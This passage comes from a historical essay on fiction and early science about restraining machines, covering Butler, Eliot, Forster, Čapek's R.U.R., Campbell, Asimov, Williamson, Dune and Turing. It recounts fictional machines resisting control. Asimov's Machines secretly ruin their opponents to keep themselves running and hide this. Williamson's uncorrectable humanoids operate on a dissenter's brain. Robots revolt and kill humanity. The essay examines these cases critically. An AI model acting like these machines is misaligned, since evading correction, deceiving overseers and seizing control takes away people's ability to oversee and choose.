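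Butler almost certainly did not want anyone to destroy machines. He had argued against the idea in an 1865 article, he told both Darwin and the public that the treatise was specious, and the ban he invented led to more deaths than any machine in the book. In his letter to Darwin, he called the theory that machines are about to supplant people and become a higher form of life "obviously absurd", but he did not disown the view that people cannot do without machines. In the 1865 article he even said that a race with no tools at all would be "not men at all". A reader can therefore treat the ban as a joke and still take people's dependence on machines seriously, as Butler did.

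### The fear without the ban

George Eliot's machines are more alarming than Butler's, but her narrator does not propose to destroy them. In her 1879 chapter *Shadows Of The Coming Race*, the narrator talks with a friend, Trost, who is confident that our world will one day be "the best of all possible worlds". Trost tries to cheer the narrator up about the "extremely unpleasant and disfiguring work" that people have to do. The narrator is not reassured, and foresees machines with the means of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

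In *Erewhon* the growth of machinery keeps people busy, because engines need many stokers and colliers, whereas Eliot expected machines to leave people without work. *Babbage Meets Darwin* summarises Eliot's chapter as a sequence in which machines first replace less skilled workers and then make even the ablest minds redundant, until those minds "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". People grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" as they come to rely on machines. This physical decline is closer to the fear of Butler's defender of machines, who also thought that human bodies would waste away, than to anything in the treatise against them.

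Eliot's machines also need less from people than Butler's do. They supply, repair and reproduce themselves, so they would replace people rather than keep them as servants. They would also gain nothing from consciousness, which the chapter treats as a "fussy accompaniment" to intelligence. The narrator imagines a planet full of these machines after people have gone, holding "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody aware of any of it.

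Butler's suspicion that Eliot had copied *Erewhon* seems a little unfair given his own preface. Reviewers had linked *Erewhon* with *The Coming Race* (1871), Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about a superior people living underground. Butler replied that he had finished nearly all of his book before he saw even an advertisement for the other. When he finally read it, he was surprised at "the many little points of similarity" between two books written independently. Eliot, whose title recalls Bulwer-Lytton's, could have made the same defence of her own work.

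Forster's debt to Butler is better documented. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *Letters from E.M. Forster to Henry Festing Jones (1909-13)*, Forster attended the Erewhon Dinners that Butler's friend Jones held every year from 1908 to 1914. The earliest of the letters dates from 1909, the year of *The Machine Stops*. In a 1952 broadcast, Forster named Butler, with Jane Austen and Proust, among the writers who had most influenced his work and his view of life. He said that Butler's value lay "not in his rightness over this or that" but in the quality of his mind. It seems likely that Forster took the idea of the Machine from *Erewhon*, but this general acknowledgement does not prove it.

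The people in Forster's story spend their time on ideas while their bodies grow feeble. Taylor and Dorin point out that the Machine evolves new "food-tubes", "medicine-tubes" and "music-tubes", though Forster mentions this only in passing. The Machine can destroy people without hostile aims, by breaking down, because nothing else can keep them alive. Butler's philosopher had imagined every machine vanishing at once, which could never happen. Forster put everyone in the care of a single machine, so one breakdown has much the same effect. A ban would not help them, since switching the Machine off would kill them as surely as its failure does.

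## R.U.R. and the failure to stop making robots, 1920 to 1923

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* in 1920. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company whose island factory supplies the world with artificial workers. The play opened early in 1921 and was available in thirty languages by 1923. It popularized the word "robot", which Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) credits to Čapek's brother Josef. The Czech word *robota* means "drudgery" or "servitude", according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*.

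English-speaking audiences first met the play in a version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, published as Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). This version departs from the Czech in several passages relevant to restraint. David Wyllie's modern translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) includes much that Selver and Playfair leave out.

### Workers grown in vats

Čapek's robots are made of flesh, not metal. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, how the business began. In 1920 the physiologist Rossum came to the island to study sea life, and twelve years later he found a substance that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. He wanted to build a complete human being to prove that God was unnecessary. After ten years of work he had made a man who lived for three days.

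A younger Rossum, an engineer, took over and left out everything a worker does not need, such as happiness and a taste for music. Domin explains that the best worker is the cheapest one. The factory now mixes dough for a thousand robots at a time, grows livers and brains in vats, spins nerves in a mill and assembles the parts much as a car plant would. The robots have excellent memories, feel no pleasure and do not fear death. The best last about twenty years.

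In Wyllie's translation, the price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years, and one robot replaces two and a half workers. Domin admits that people will lose their jobs but promises that within ten years goods will cost nothing and nobody will be poor. Helena has come on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free the robots, but she stays and marries him.

When the story resumes ten years later, workers have rioted and smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the rioters, and governments have turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. It also reports a week without a recorded birth anywhere in the world. Robots in Le Havre have founded an organisation and appealed to robots everywhere. The robots seize the weapons, railways and ships,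 and then kill every human except Alquist, the company's head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They discover afterwards that they cannot make more robots. At the end two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek gives almost everyone in *R.U.R.* a reason for letting the factory run, and readers can judge how good those reasons are. The play is not evidence of how real companies or governments would behave.

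### Why the factory keeps running

On the morning of the revolt, Helena asks Dr Gall, the head of research, why people have stopped having children. He does not know, but he connects it with the robots, who have made people superfluous. In the Selver and Playfair version, he adds that all the universities are sending petitions to restrict production because they expect mankind to die out, but the shareholders "won't hear of it". Governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad". When Helena asks whether anyone has called for production to stop altogether, Gall says nobody has the courage, since "people would stone him to death".

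A modern edition of the Czech text, Čapek's *R U R* (1920), has the stoning but not the petitions, so either the petitions come from another version of the text or the English adapters added them. The Czech also has an exchange, missing from the English stage version, in which Helena asks what would happen if somebody suddenly stopped production. Gall replies that it would be a terrible blow, because people would have to go back to where they used to be, unless it was already too late.

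Alquist puts this dependence argument more harshly in the same texts. He says the robots have created a paradise in which people don't even have to reach for their food, and that women will not bear children to men who have become useless. Čapek never explains how idleness could make the whole world infertile. The missing births make sense as an image of people who are no longer needed, but they are poor evidence about what machines would do.

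Gall also exaggerates the harm of closing the factory. The existing robots would go on working until they wore out, which would take up to twenty years for the best of them. People could use that time to take back the work, but a company or country could not easily do so alone. Busman, the commercial director, says in Wyllie's translation that factories without robots are going bankrupt, and a government that gave up its robot soldiers would presumably have to face those of other countries.

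Samuel Butler's philosopher had also blamed rivalry for the advance of machines, but in *R.U.R.* the rivals are the company's customers. One company owns the secret of making robots, so it could stop without fear that a competitor would take over the trade. Restraint is far easier than in most such stories because only one board of directors has to agree. The managers show that they can stop when they halt production within days of ships no longer arriving at the island.

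### Radius and the stamping mill

The company already has a rule for dangerous robots. Now and then a robot throws down its work, grinds its teeth or smashes whatever it is holding. In the opening scene the managers call this "robot cramp" and blame a manufacturing fault. In both the Czech edition and the English stage version they destroy any robot that has an attack, but Gall calls this "a strict order" only in the English version.

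Helena has always seen the attacks as signs of a soul. Ten years later, a robot called Radius has an attack and breaks some statues. Helena had put him in the library so that he could read everything and show the world that robots were people's equals. He now tells her that he wants to have no master and to be master over people. She calls him mad but still writes to Domin asking him to spare Radius.

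Gall examines Radius first. He pricks the robot's hand with a needle, watches his pupils and, in the English version, listens to his heart, which flutters with fear when Gall describes the mill. He decides this was no ordinary fit and names "stubbornness, anger or revolt" as possible causes. He has already warned Helena that keeping Radius is dangerous. Before the attack on the house, then, Helena has heard Radius say that he means to rule and Gall has diagnosed a possible revolt, but they let him go because Helena is sorry for him.

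If the company had obeyed the rule, it would have lost one robot, Radius. This would probably not have prevented the uprising, because the robots in Le Havre had organised at least a week earlier. But Radius goes on to lead the attack on the island. Helena protects him again when Fabry, the chief engineer, aims a revolver at him.

The rule was a poor safeguard even when people followed it. It applied to one robot at a time, after an outburst, and the managers ground up the robot without finding out whether the outbursts had a common cause. As long as they saw each outburst as a defect, they had no reason to change anything except the defective robot. Domin noticed worrying signs six months before the revolt, but he kept the factory going and ordered a gunboat in case he and his friends had to escape.

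### Alquist's prayer

Alquist is the one director who never believed in Domin's paradise. When the directors first meet Helena, he argues that there was something good in serving others and in being tired after a day's work. When he is anxious, he takes off his director's coat and lays bricks, and in Wyllie's translation he says he has been anxious for years.

Alquist tells Helena that he also prays, asking God to enlighten Domin and those who have gone astray, to "destroy their work", to return people to their labours and to "deliver us from the Robots". This is the most complete restraint anyone in the play proposes, but he asks only God for it. Although he is one of the managers and already foresees the destruction of mankind, he never asks the others to close the factory. When Helena asks whether he prays to save mankind, he answers, in the fuller text, that he does it for the peace of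 his soul.

The prayer comes too late only because Alquist has not raised his fears with the board. He had years to argue with Domin, and might have failed, but he would have lost little by trying. Later, when the directors vote on whether to sell the secret of the robots to save their lives, he again leaves the decision to God.

Alquist's request would also be hard on other people. While the house is under siege, Domin tells him that work was too hard and life was too hard, and that he wanted no soul "to be broken by other people's machinery". Alquist chooses to lay bricks and can go back to being a director whenever he likes, but most labourers had no such choice. Still, Domin's defence is weakened because the labourers did not reach his paradise peacefully, and those who objected to losing their work faced armed robots.

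### Burning the manuscript

Helena is the only person who acts to stop production. That morning she has already begged Domin to close the factory and take them all away, but he said it was impossible just then. After talking with Gall, she burns both copies of old Rossum's manuscript, without which nobody can make a robot.

Helena knows that births have ceased and that nobody else will call for an end to the robots. She does not know what the manuscript is for, or that the robots have risen, because the men have agreed to keep the uprising from her. The directors had planned to escape on the gunboat with the manuscript, which Gall calls "our trump card", and wait until the robots, unable to reproduce, came "on their knees". They explain this to Helena minutes after she has burned it, when the arrival of a mail boat has convinced them that the danger is over.

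In fact the boat has brought only leaflets ordering robots to kill all mankind. With the house surrounded, Busman proposes trading the manuscript and the factory to the robots for a ship to carry away the thirty or so people on the island. Domin sees that this would save a few lives at the risk of enslaving everyone else. Busman suggests selling the secret and then shelling the factory from the sea. Domin refuses to cheat, and three of his colleagues vote for an honest sale. Helena confesses only when he goes to fetch the papers. Gall cannot reconstruct the formula without experiments that might take years.

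The bargain might have failed anyway. The robots have orders to spare nobody, and they do not yet know how badly they need the formula. Domin's plan depends on waiting about a month for them to realize it, but the people in the house have less than a day. A year later, the robots' machines produce only shapeless flesh, eight million robots have died, and the rest offer Alquist the whole earth for the formula.

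The fire ends production completely. Butler's Erewhonians never wiped out their knowledge of machines, but Rossum's secret is easier to destroy because the company has guarded it so well. The fire does not affect the existing robots, however, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Halting manufacture would have taken years to make people safer. Some of the men see merit in what Helena has done. In Wyllie's translation, they reckon that the robots will die out within twenty years, and that even a few savages on a remote island could then begin civilisation again. They are right that the robots will die out, but no such survivors appear.

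If Helena had burned the papers several years earlier, before the robots were organised and armed, people would have faced hardship while they learned to work again. Because she waited, they also lost the only thing they could trade for their lives. The men had made her mistake more likely by hiding the revolt from her to spare her worry.

### Robots who cannot understand one another

Domin's remedy is to make more robots. While he still believes the revolt has failed, he announces that the company will replace its single factory with one in every country. Each will make "National Robots" with their own colour and language. People will encourage them to hate robots from other factories, so that they can never unite again. He wants to keep mankind going for another hundred years, which he thinks is long enough for people to develop fully.

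This is the only attempt that builds the restraint into the robots themselves. Domin has learned from the appeal in Le Havre that robots everywhere can act together, and he wants to remove that ability while keeping their labour. The plan would do nothing about the millions of Universal Robots already at work. It would also give every country its own factory, and perhaps the secret of making robots, so no single company could ever again end production by itself.

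The danger of Domin's plan is even plainer, since robots have just massacred civilians in a war between human governments and he proposes to fill every country with robots who hate foreigners. These robots might be less likely to unite against mankind, but they would be well suited to fighting its wars. Helena finds this dreadful and begs him again to close the factory. Domin does not yet know that the formula has burned, which makes his plan impossible. A few minutes later Fabry comes in with the robots' orders.

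### The quarrel over blame

In the third act of the English version, the besieged men argue about who is to blame for the revolt. Gall first says it was a crime for Europe to teach robots to fight, and Alquist replies that the crime was making them at all. Domin says he regrets nothing, since he wanted to free people from drudgery, but Alquist tells him that the shareholders wanted only dividends. Gall then blames himself, because over the past three years he has secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly by making them more irritable. He believes this turned them from machines into beings who know their own strength and hate people.

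Helena says she persuaded Dr. Gall to change the robots, hoping that if they were a little more human they would understand people and not hate them. Domin answers that "nobody can hate man more than man". In Wyllie's translation, Helena also admits that she was afraid of the robots, which the earlier English version omits. Her request was therefore partly an attempt to make the robots safer.

Busman dismisses Gall's confession because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, which Busman thinks is "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots, because a revolt was bound to follow once they were stronger than people. When Domin asks whether he is accusing the management, Busman says that demand controls output. In the fuller text, he compares the orders to an avalanche to which every greedy little customer added a pebble, while the directors chattered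 about progress.

The robots' numbers explain their victory better than their rebellion, since a few leaders may be enough to start a revolt. In the Czech original, Damon, the best of Gall's altered robots, goes to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots later found their organisation, and he ends up speaking for the robot government. English audiences missed this clue to how the revolt began. Selver's translation merged two robot characters into one, according to Seton Hill University, and without Damon, Busman's dismissal of Gall's experiment sounds more convincing than Čapek made it.

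Gall's changes do not fully explain what happened either. Robots were having attacks at least seven years before he made those changes. In the opening scene he is working on pain nerves, because robots that feel no pain keep damaging themselves, and he defends this as good industry. In the last act of Wyllie's translation, the robots say that they gained a soul through "pain and horror". If they are right, an ordinary product improvement helped make them dangerous, and nobody had treated it as a safety question.

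Busman's appeal to demand is the weakest defence. Customers could order as many robots as they liked, but only this company could make them, and it had stopped work a few days before. It would have lost a great deal of money by refusing orders earlier, and Gall may be right that people would have attacked whoever suggested it. This explains why the directors did not want to stop, but it does not show that demand forced them to continue.

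### Labour, war or machines

The London production prompted a public debate at the St Martin's Theatre on 21 June 1923. According to The Spectator (1923), the writer G. K. Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism. He warned that the directors of an over-mechanised life might cause a "super-Robot" to produce whatever he liked and starve everyone else, until the people rose up and removed the super-Robot. Commander Kenworthy saw lessons in the play about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, and thought this was why its scientists try to divide the robots. Bernard Shaw also spoke.

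Čapek thought critics were paying too much attention to the robots. In a reply in The Saturday Review, which Seton Hill University quotes, he said he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". This is evidence against reading the play mainly as a forecast about artificial beings, though it does not show which human failing he had in mind.

The text offers some support for each of the London speakers' readings. It can be read as a play about labour, since robots are the cheapest possible workers, their appeal to "Robots of the world" sounds like a socialist manifesto, and they spare the one man who does manual labour. The evidence that it is about war is nearly as strong. Governments arm the robots and teach them to kill, and in the epilogue Radius tells Alquist that "slaughter and domination" are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and advises him to read history. Busman's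 avalanche supports a third reading, in which the danger is mass production that nobody controls.

What restraint would mean depends on whether the robots stand for workers or machines. If they stand for workers, the order to destroy them is murder and the remedy is to free them, as Helena's League wanted, whereas if they stand for machines, the remedy is to stop making them. Helena arrives to liberate the robots and ends by burning the instructions for making them, and in Čapek's play both attempts contribute to the disaster.

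The play has an obvious weakness as a warning about machines, because its robots are living creatures who revolt after they become more like people. Anyone who expects machines to stay unfeeling can reasonably say that the plot doesn't apply. The account of the factory is harder to dismiss. Governments and employers would have had the same reasons to keep buying useful machines that had no feelings, and people could have come to depend on them without any revolt. The readings about labour, war and mass production are compatible with the warning because they explain who wanted the robots and why nobody stopped making them.

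Recent scholarship has returned to what the robots are made of. Jitka Čejková's volume for MIT Press, *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*, includes a new translation of the play by Štěpán Šimek. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a review of the book (Bolton, 2024), also treats the play as a vision of artificial life. That description fits Čapek's robots, which are made with vats and nerve mills, better than the image of metal figures that the word "robot" now suggests.

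Many early spectators seem to have enjoyed the play mainly as a spectacle. The Theatre Guild's *Producer's Note* (1923) claims an "immediate and enthusiastic welcome" for the first New York performance, which the Guild staged on 9 October 1922. In London, The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) called it a melodrama that people could mistake for a play of ideas, and judged it disappointing as one. Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) described an inventor who went into the "Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale" and whose creations then wiped out the human race. That summary omits the shareholders, governments and customers, leaving only the maker and his murderous creatures, the kind of robot story that Isaac Asimov later set out to replace.

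## Built-in laws and a religious ban in fiction, 1929 to 1965

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, predicted that some people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and live in space. He admitted that he found the idea distasteful and expected most people to hate it. He thought their hatred might stop the process if a severe crisis struck mechanical civilisation. But so far, he wrote, "the mechanists have always been the victors", because each change gives more power to those who bring it about.

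Bernal also considered whether the human race could avoid the fight by splitting. Technicians and experts, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves, and everyone else would stay as they were. The second group would live in comfort but have no say in what the first group did. By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, Bernal wrote, it would be too late to act. The earth might become "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know anyone was watching them, or the altered people might reduce the others' numbers in self-defence. The split has the same weakness as the renunciation of machines in Butler's *Erewhon*, where a country that gives up machines has no protection against countries that keep them.

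Bernal saw two obstacles to the split, both of which he expected to weaken with time. Science depends on the rest of the population for practical help and talented recruits. Scientists also feel that they belong to humanity, and would be more shocked than anyone to learn that they were founding a new species. Bernal thought "very sane reactionaries" would always urge people to remain in their natural state, but he expected the consequences of what people had already done to carry the reactionaries along with everyone else.

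### Campbell's two endings

In *The Last Evolution*, the American writer John W. Campbell (1932) let machines inherit the solar system without rebelling. Invaders from another star attack the earth, and the machines defend people by designing better machines within days. They save only two men, one of whom decides that man was always a parasite and that the machines will do better without him. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the 2012 timeline, lists the story beside Butler's call to destroy machines, but nobody in the story wants to restrain the machines. It comes closest to restraint when a machine called F-2 creates a being of pure energy, which immediately attacks him. He destroys it with a power plant he built beforehand and still controls. His second attempt produces a friendly being, and Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently.

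In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), which the blogger mporcius (2021) retells from the original magazine, a machine restrains itself. People on a distant planet built it and told it to improve their lives. It took over their work and their government, and over many generations they became ignorant and worshipped it as a god. The Machine concluded that it was harming them and left. It then did the same work on Earth, and in the early twenty-second century it leaves again for the same reason.

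Food and heating stop everywhere at once. Most people turn savage, and some become cannibals. A minority survive because they had taken up old skills as a hobby, including a man who has built an aeroplane the Machine had forbidden anyone to fly. The Machine had foreseen many deaths and accepted them for the good of the race. Yet its remedy fails by its own standard, because after a few generations the survivors' descendants drift south, where food grows wild, and begin to worship the Machine's memory.

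Much of the suffering comes from how suddenly the Machine leaves. It could have handed back the farms and the heating over a generation, and nothing in the plot forces it to hurry. It also doesn't ask people whether they want it to go, so it makes even that decision for them.

### The Three Laws

Isaac Asimov wrote about robots as tools that engineers had made safe. His story *Runaround* (1942) sets out three laws that the makers build into every robot's brain:

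1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, provided that this breaks neither of the other two laws.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Hours later they find him running in circles around the selenium pool and talking nonsense. A danger near the pool could destroy him, so the Third Law requires him to keep away while the Second requires him to go on.

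The Second Law normally overrides the Third, but the laws work in Speedy's brain as impulses that can be stronger or weaker. The engineer gave the instruction casually, so the impulse to obey is weak. Speedy is also an expensive model, so his makers have strengthened his impulse to protect himself. The order pulls him forward equally hard wherever he is, while the danger pushes him back harder the closer he gets to the pool. He circles the pool at the distance where the two impulses are equal, because he retreats if he moves closer and advances if he moves away.

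The engineers first use chemicals to increase the danger, which only moves the point of balance further out. Then one of them walks into the sun, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy recovers and saves him. The First Law hadn't overridden them earlier because nobody had told Speedy that the men's lives depended on the selenium.

The laws produce a useless and dangerous result, though no robot attacks anyone, because the makers adjusted one of the laws to protect an investment. Fixing the problem depends on an engineer who understands the laws well enough to work out what has gone wrong and is willing to risk his life on his answer.

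### Asimov's case against fear

Asimov called the older plot, in which a creature destroys its maker, the "Frankenstein complex". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that the name suits machines badly, because the creatures in both *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* are living organisms. According to the same essay, Asimov thought people feared robots out of ignorance and superstition, and that the rich and powerful encouraged the fear for their own ends. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that people would build safeguards into robots, just as they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs.

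This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that made creatures must turn on their makers, but a weaker defence of built-in limits in general. A hilt works because everyone agrees that a knife should not cut the hand that holds it. To obey the First Law, however, a robot must recognise harm, and people disagree about what harm is.

Asimov trusted the safeguards more than his characters do. In *I, Robot* (1950), which collects the early stories, trade unions object to competition for jobs and some religious groups object to robots as such. By 2007 most governments have banned robots on Earth except for scientific research. The manufacturer turns to markets in space, which is why Speedy works on Mercury. The ban therefore moves robots off Earth but does not stop their improvement, and it exposes the few people who work with them to whatever goes wrong.

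Asimov also saw that the First Law could protect people too much. In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), researchers at a space station have to work briefly in weak radiation, and the robots keep interrupting them by rushing in to pull them out. The authorities secretly order some robots without the clause that forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is appalled because these robots could kill. She explains that one could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to.

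### Machines that run the economy

*The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, is set in 2052, when huge stationary computers called the Machines plan the world's production. They obey the same laws as robots and have ended war and unemployment. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, is worried about small errors that the Machines should not make. There is too much steel, a canal is behind schedule, and a few people have lost their jobs. He suspects the Society for Humanity, whose influential members dislike the Machines and may be ignoring their instructions, and considers outlawing it.

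Calvin tells him that there have been no mistakes. The Machines know that some managers will disobey, and their instructions allow for this. They have also widened the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that their own destruction would do humanity the greatest harm, because humanity now depends on them. They protect themselves by arranging small losses that remove their opponents from positions of influence, while hurting those opponents as little as possible. They would not admit this if asked, because knowing it might make people unhappy.

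The Machines dominate people, even though they have broken none of their laws. They decide what happens to people and defeat opposition before it can become effective. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. She tells him that people never controlled their future, because economic forces and the fortunes of war always did.

Calvin is right that nobody planned the slumps and wars of the past, but people could study the forces behind them and sometimes change them. The Machines, unlike those forces, anticipate any attempt to change the system. Calvin's comparison also omits their secrecy. If the arrangement is as good as she thinks, people might accept it openly, but the Machines never let them choose.

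The earlier ban does not help, because it was aimed at robots that walk among people. Asimov's governments restrained those robots out of fear, then handed the economy to stationary machines that give advice.

Campbell's Machine and Asimov's Machines have almost the same task, but Campbell's leaves for people's good, while Asimov's stay for the same reason. A rule that only forbids harm cannot decide between these choices, because they depend on what counts as harm. Campbell's Machine counts the loss of people's ability to manage without help, while Asimov's Machines count the disorder that would follow if they left.

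### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, when Campbell was its editor. It begins with Underhill, whose business selling clumsy household robots in a small town is failing. A new shop opens, staffed entirely by graceful black "humanoids" whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer a free trial in every home, with no money down.

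The humanoids take over within days and without violence. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he need not work. The bank refuses Underhill another loan because it no longer expects his business to survive. The humanoids ask business owners to sign over their property in exchange for service, and a trucking company has already done so. When Underhill insists on keeping his own firm, a humanoid tells him he can't, because people no longer need to look after themselves. He drives through a red light, and the humanoid that stops him explains that driving is too dangerous for people. It says that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once the humanoids supervise everyone completely.

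Much of this would happen with any competitor that was cheaper and better, and nobody forces the salesman or the trucking company to accept. But each person who accepts leaves the others with fewer ways to refuse. Butler's philosopher had expected people to slip into dependence on machines in the same way, though over thousands of years.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. Later in *With Folded Hands*, he explains that his discoveries had led to a war that ruined his planet. He built the humanoids to protect people from one another, and made it impossible for people to interfere with them so that nobody could turn them into weapons. He tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, but fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented, with no memory of what he has done. Underhill has seen what happens to people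 who object, and in a passage that the publisher Galaxy Press reprints, he hurriedly declares himself "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive" and adds that they won't have to operate on him.

The humanoids follow their rule. Sledge named two things he wanted, service and safety, and left out everything else that people value. When the two conflict, the humanoids choose safety, just as Asimov's First Law ranks above his Second. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a life in which "anything dangerous, exciting, or new" is forbidden. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the story as an early example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its given aim in a way its makers would have rejected. The mathematician Norbert Wiener soon gave a similar warning about real machines.

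An Asimov robot that took the clause about inaction literally would also have to stop Underhill from driving. Most of Asimov's robots respond only to close and obvious dangers, a limit the laws don't state. Williamson removed this limit. His humanoids share one brain that knows what is happening on many planets, so they can foresee far more harm than Speedy can. The same kind of rule therefore requires far more of them, and a safeguard that works in a weak machine may become oppressive in a powerful one.

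Sledge's other mistake was to make the humanoids impossible to correct. He had a sensible reason, since he had watched people misuse his earlier inventions. But as a result, even he, the one person who understood what had gone wrong, could not change the directive.

Williamson told the critic Larry McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote the story just after the atomic bomb, when it seemed that well-meant inventions might have disastrous consequences. It grew out of an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot was physically superior to him. Looking back, he also traced its feeling to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother kept him in a crib for too long because there were scorpions on the floor. The story also looks like a reply to Asimov. Stoddard, in an appreciation written when it won a prize in 2018, treats it as part of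 a conversation among science-fiction writers about one another's work. Williamson may well have had Asimov in mind too, but his own remarks are not evidence that he did.

Williamson told McCaffery that any utopia without technology was "simply wrongheaded", and that people would not willingly give up antibiotics or electricity. But he had no convincing remedy for the danger he had described. In the sequel, *The Humanoids*, people resist with psychic powers, which was Campbell's idea. Williamson had planned an ending in which the humanoids acquire those powers too and brainwash everyone into believing they are happy. He thought the published ending was so ambiguous that no two reviewers read it the same way.

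### The Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) returns to the idea of a ban. About ten thousand years before the story begins, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed computers, thinking machines and conscious robots throughout the inhabited planets. Its chief commandment remains in scripture as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

The name suggests Samuel Butler, and the history resembles the one in *Erewhon*, since in both books people fight a long war over machines and then live without them for centuries. But *Dune* does not explain the name or mention *Erewhon*. The name and the likeness make an allusion probable, though they do not prove that Butler influenced Herbert. A letter or interview in which Herbert named his source would settle the matter.

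Herbert's ban is better aimed than Butler's. The Erewhonians outlawed machines by age, whereas Herbert's people keep spaceships, aircraft and mining machinery, and forbid only machines that imitate thought. But nobody can look up whether a machine resembles a mind, as they could its age. Even the Reverend Mother who discusses the commandment with the young hero, Paul Atreides, thinks it should have been worded to forbid machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. Enforcement is also uneven, because two planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad and still lead in machine-making.

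She also explains the revolt. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". On her account the rulers were human, so the Jihad took away a means by which some people ruled others, which is not strictly the same as ending domination by machines. Her explanation is closer to Butler's 1865 article, in which machines are limbs and the rich have more of them, than to the treatise in *Erewhon*.

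Many readers know a different version, from three prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson published between 2002 and 2004. In these books, a computer network called Omnius enslaves humanity. A robot murders Serena Butler's child, and her cause becomes a holy war. The free humans win by using nuclear weapons to destroy every planet the machines hold, which also kills millions of human slaves. The prequels keep a trace of the older explanation, because Omnius seizes power from a small group of people who had used machines to conquer everyone else. But the war is against machines with aims of their own, which the Reverend Mother's account doesn't require, so people who cite *Dune* as a story about a robot uprising are relying on the prequels.

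The two versions support different kinds of restraint. If Omnius is the danger, a machine that reliably obeyed people would be safe. If the danger is people who own thinking machines, obedience makes it worse, because the machines will do whatever their owners want. Sledge had tried to prevent such misuse by building humanoids that no owner could misdirect, but the humanoids themselves became the danger.

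In *Dune*, trained people do the work that computers once did. Mentats are human computers who advise the noble families. The Bene Gesserit, the Reverend Mother's sisterhood, trains its members in politics and in control of the mind and body. The Spacing Guild's navigators guide ships between the stars. The Reverend Mother believes that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and in the novel the abilities of these specialists support her view.

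Ordinary people gain much less. They live under an emperor and hereditary nobles, and the schools that replaced the computers serve those rulers or pursue plans of their own. A ruler can also own a human computer. After capturing the Atreides family's Mentat, the villain, Baron Harkonnen, has him secretly poisoned and then has an antidote put in his food for as long as he is useful.

The ban has not ended dependence either. The Guild's navigators need a drug called spice to steer, and it comes from a single desert planet. Without the navigators, trade and travel between the planets would stop. At the end of the novel, Paul threatens to destroy the source of the spice, and the Guild gives way.

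## Turing and Wiener bring the warning into science, 1947 to 1964

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, when very few people had seen an electronic computer, newspapers warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control". According to Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, the press found the pilot model of the ACE, a computer that the English mathematician Alan Turing had designed, "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener both warned in public that machines might take control, and both cited Samuel Butler. Unlike earlier authors, they understood how computers worked, and neither asked for a ban.

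### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast on 15 May and repeated in July, he mainly defended the view that it was not unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He also said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" People would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought the danger from machines was "much closer" than the theoretical danger of being superseded by pigs or rats. Nobody worries about those animals, he said, because people have lived with them for so long without their intelligence increasing much.

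Turing gave his reasons for expecting machines to overtake people in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He asked listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage people would have to expect "the machines to take control", in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

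Turing's word "mentioned" is accurate, because no machine takes control in *Erewhon* and only a philosopher predicts that one will. Turing's debt to Butler is documented, but he borrowed the conclusion more than the argument. Butler's philosopher thought people would lose control because they needed machines and competed to improve them, whereas Turing thought they would lose it because machines would be cleverer. He did not explain why cleverer machines would also be in charge, even though clever people often work for less clever ones.

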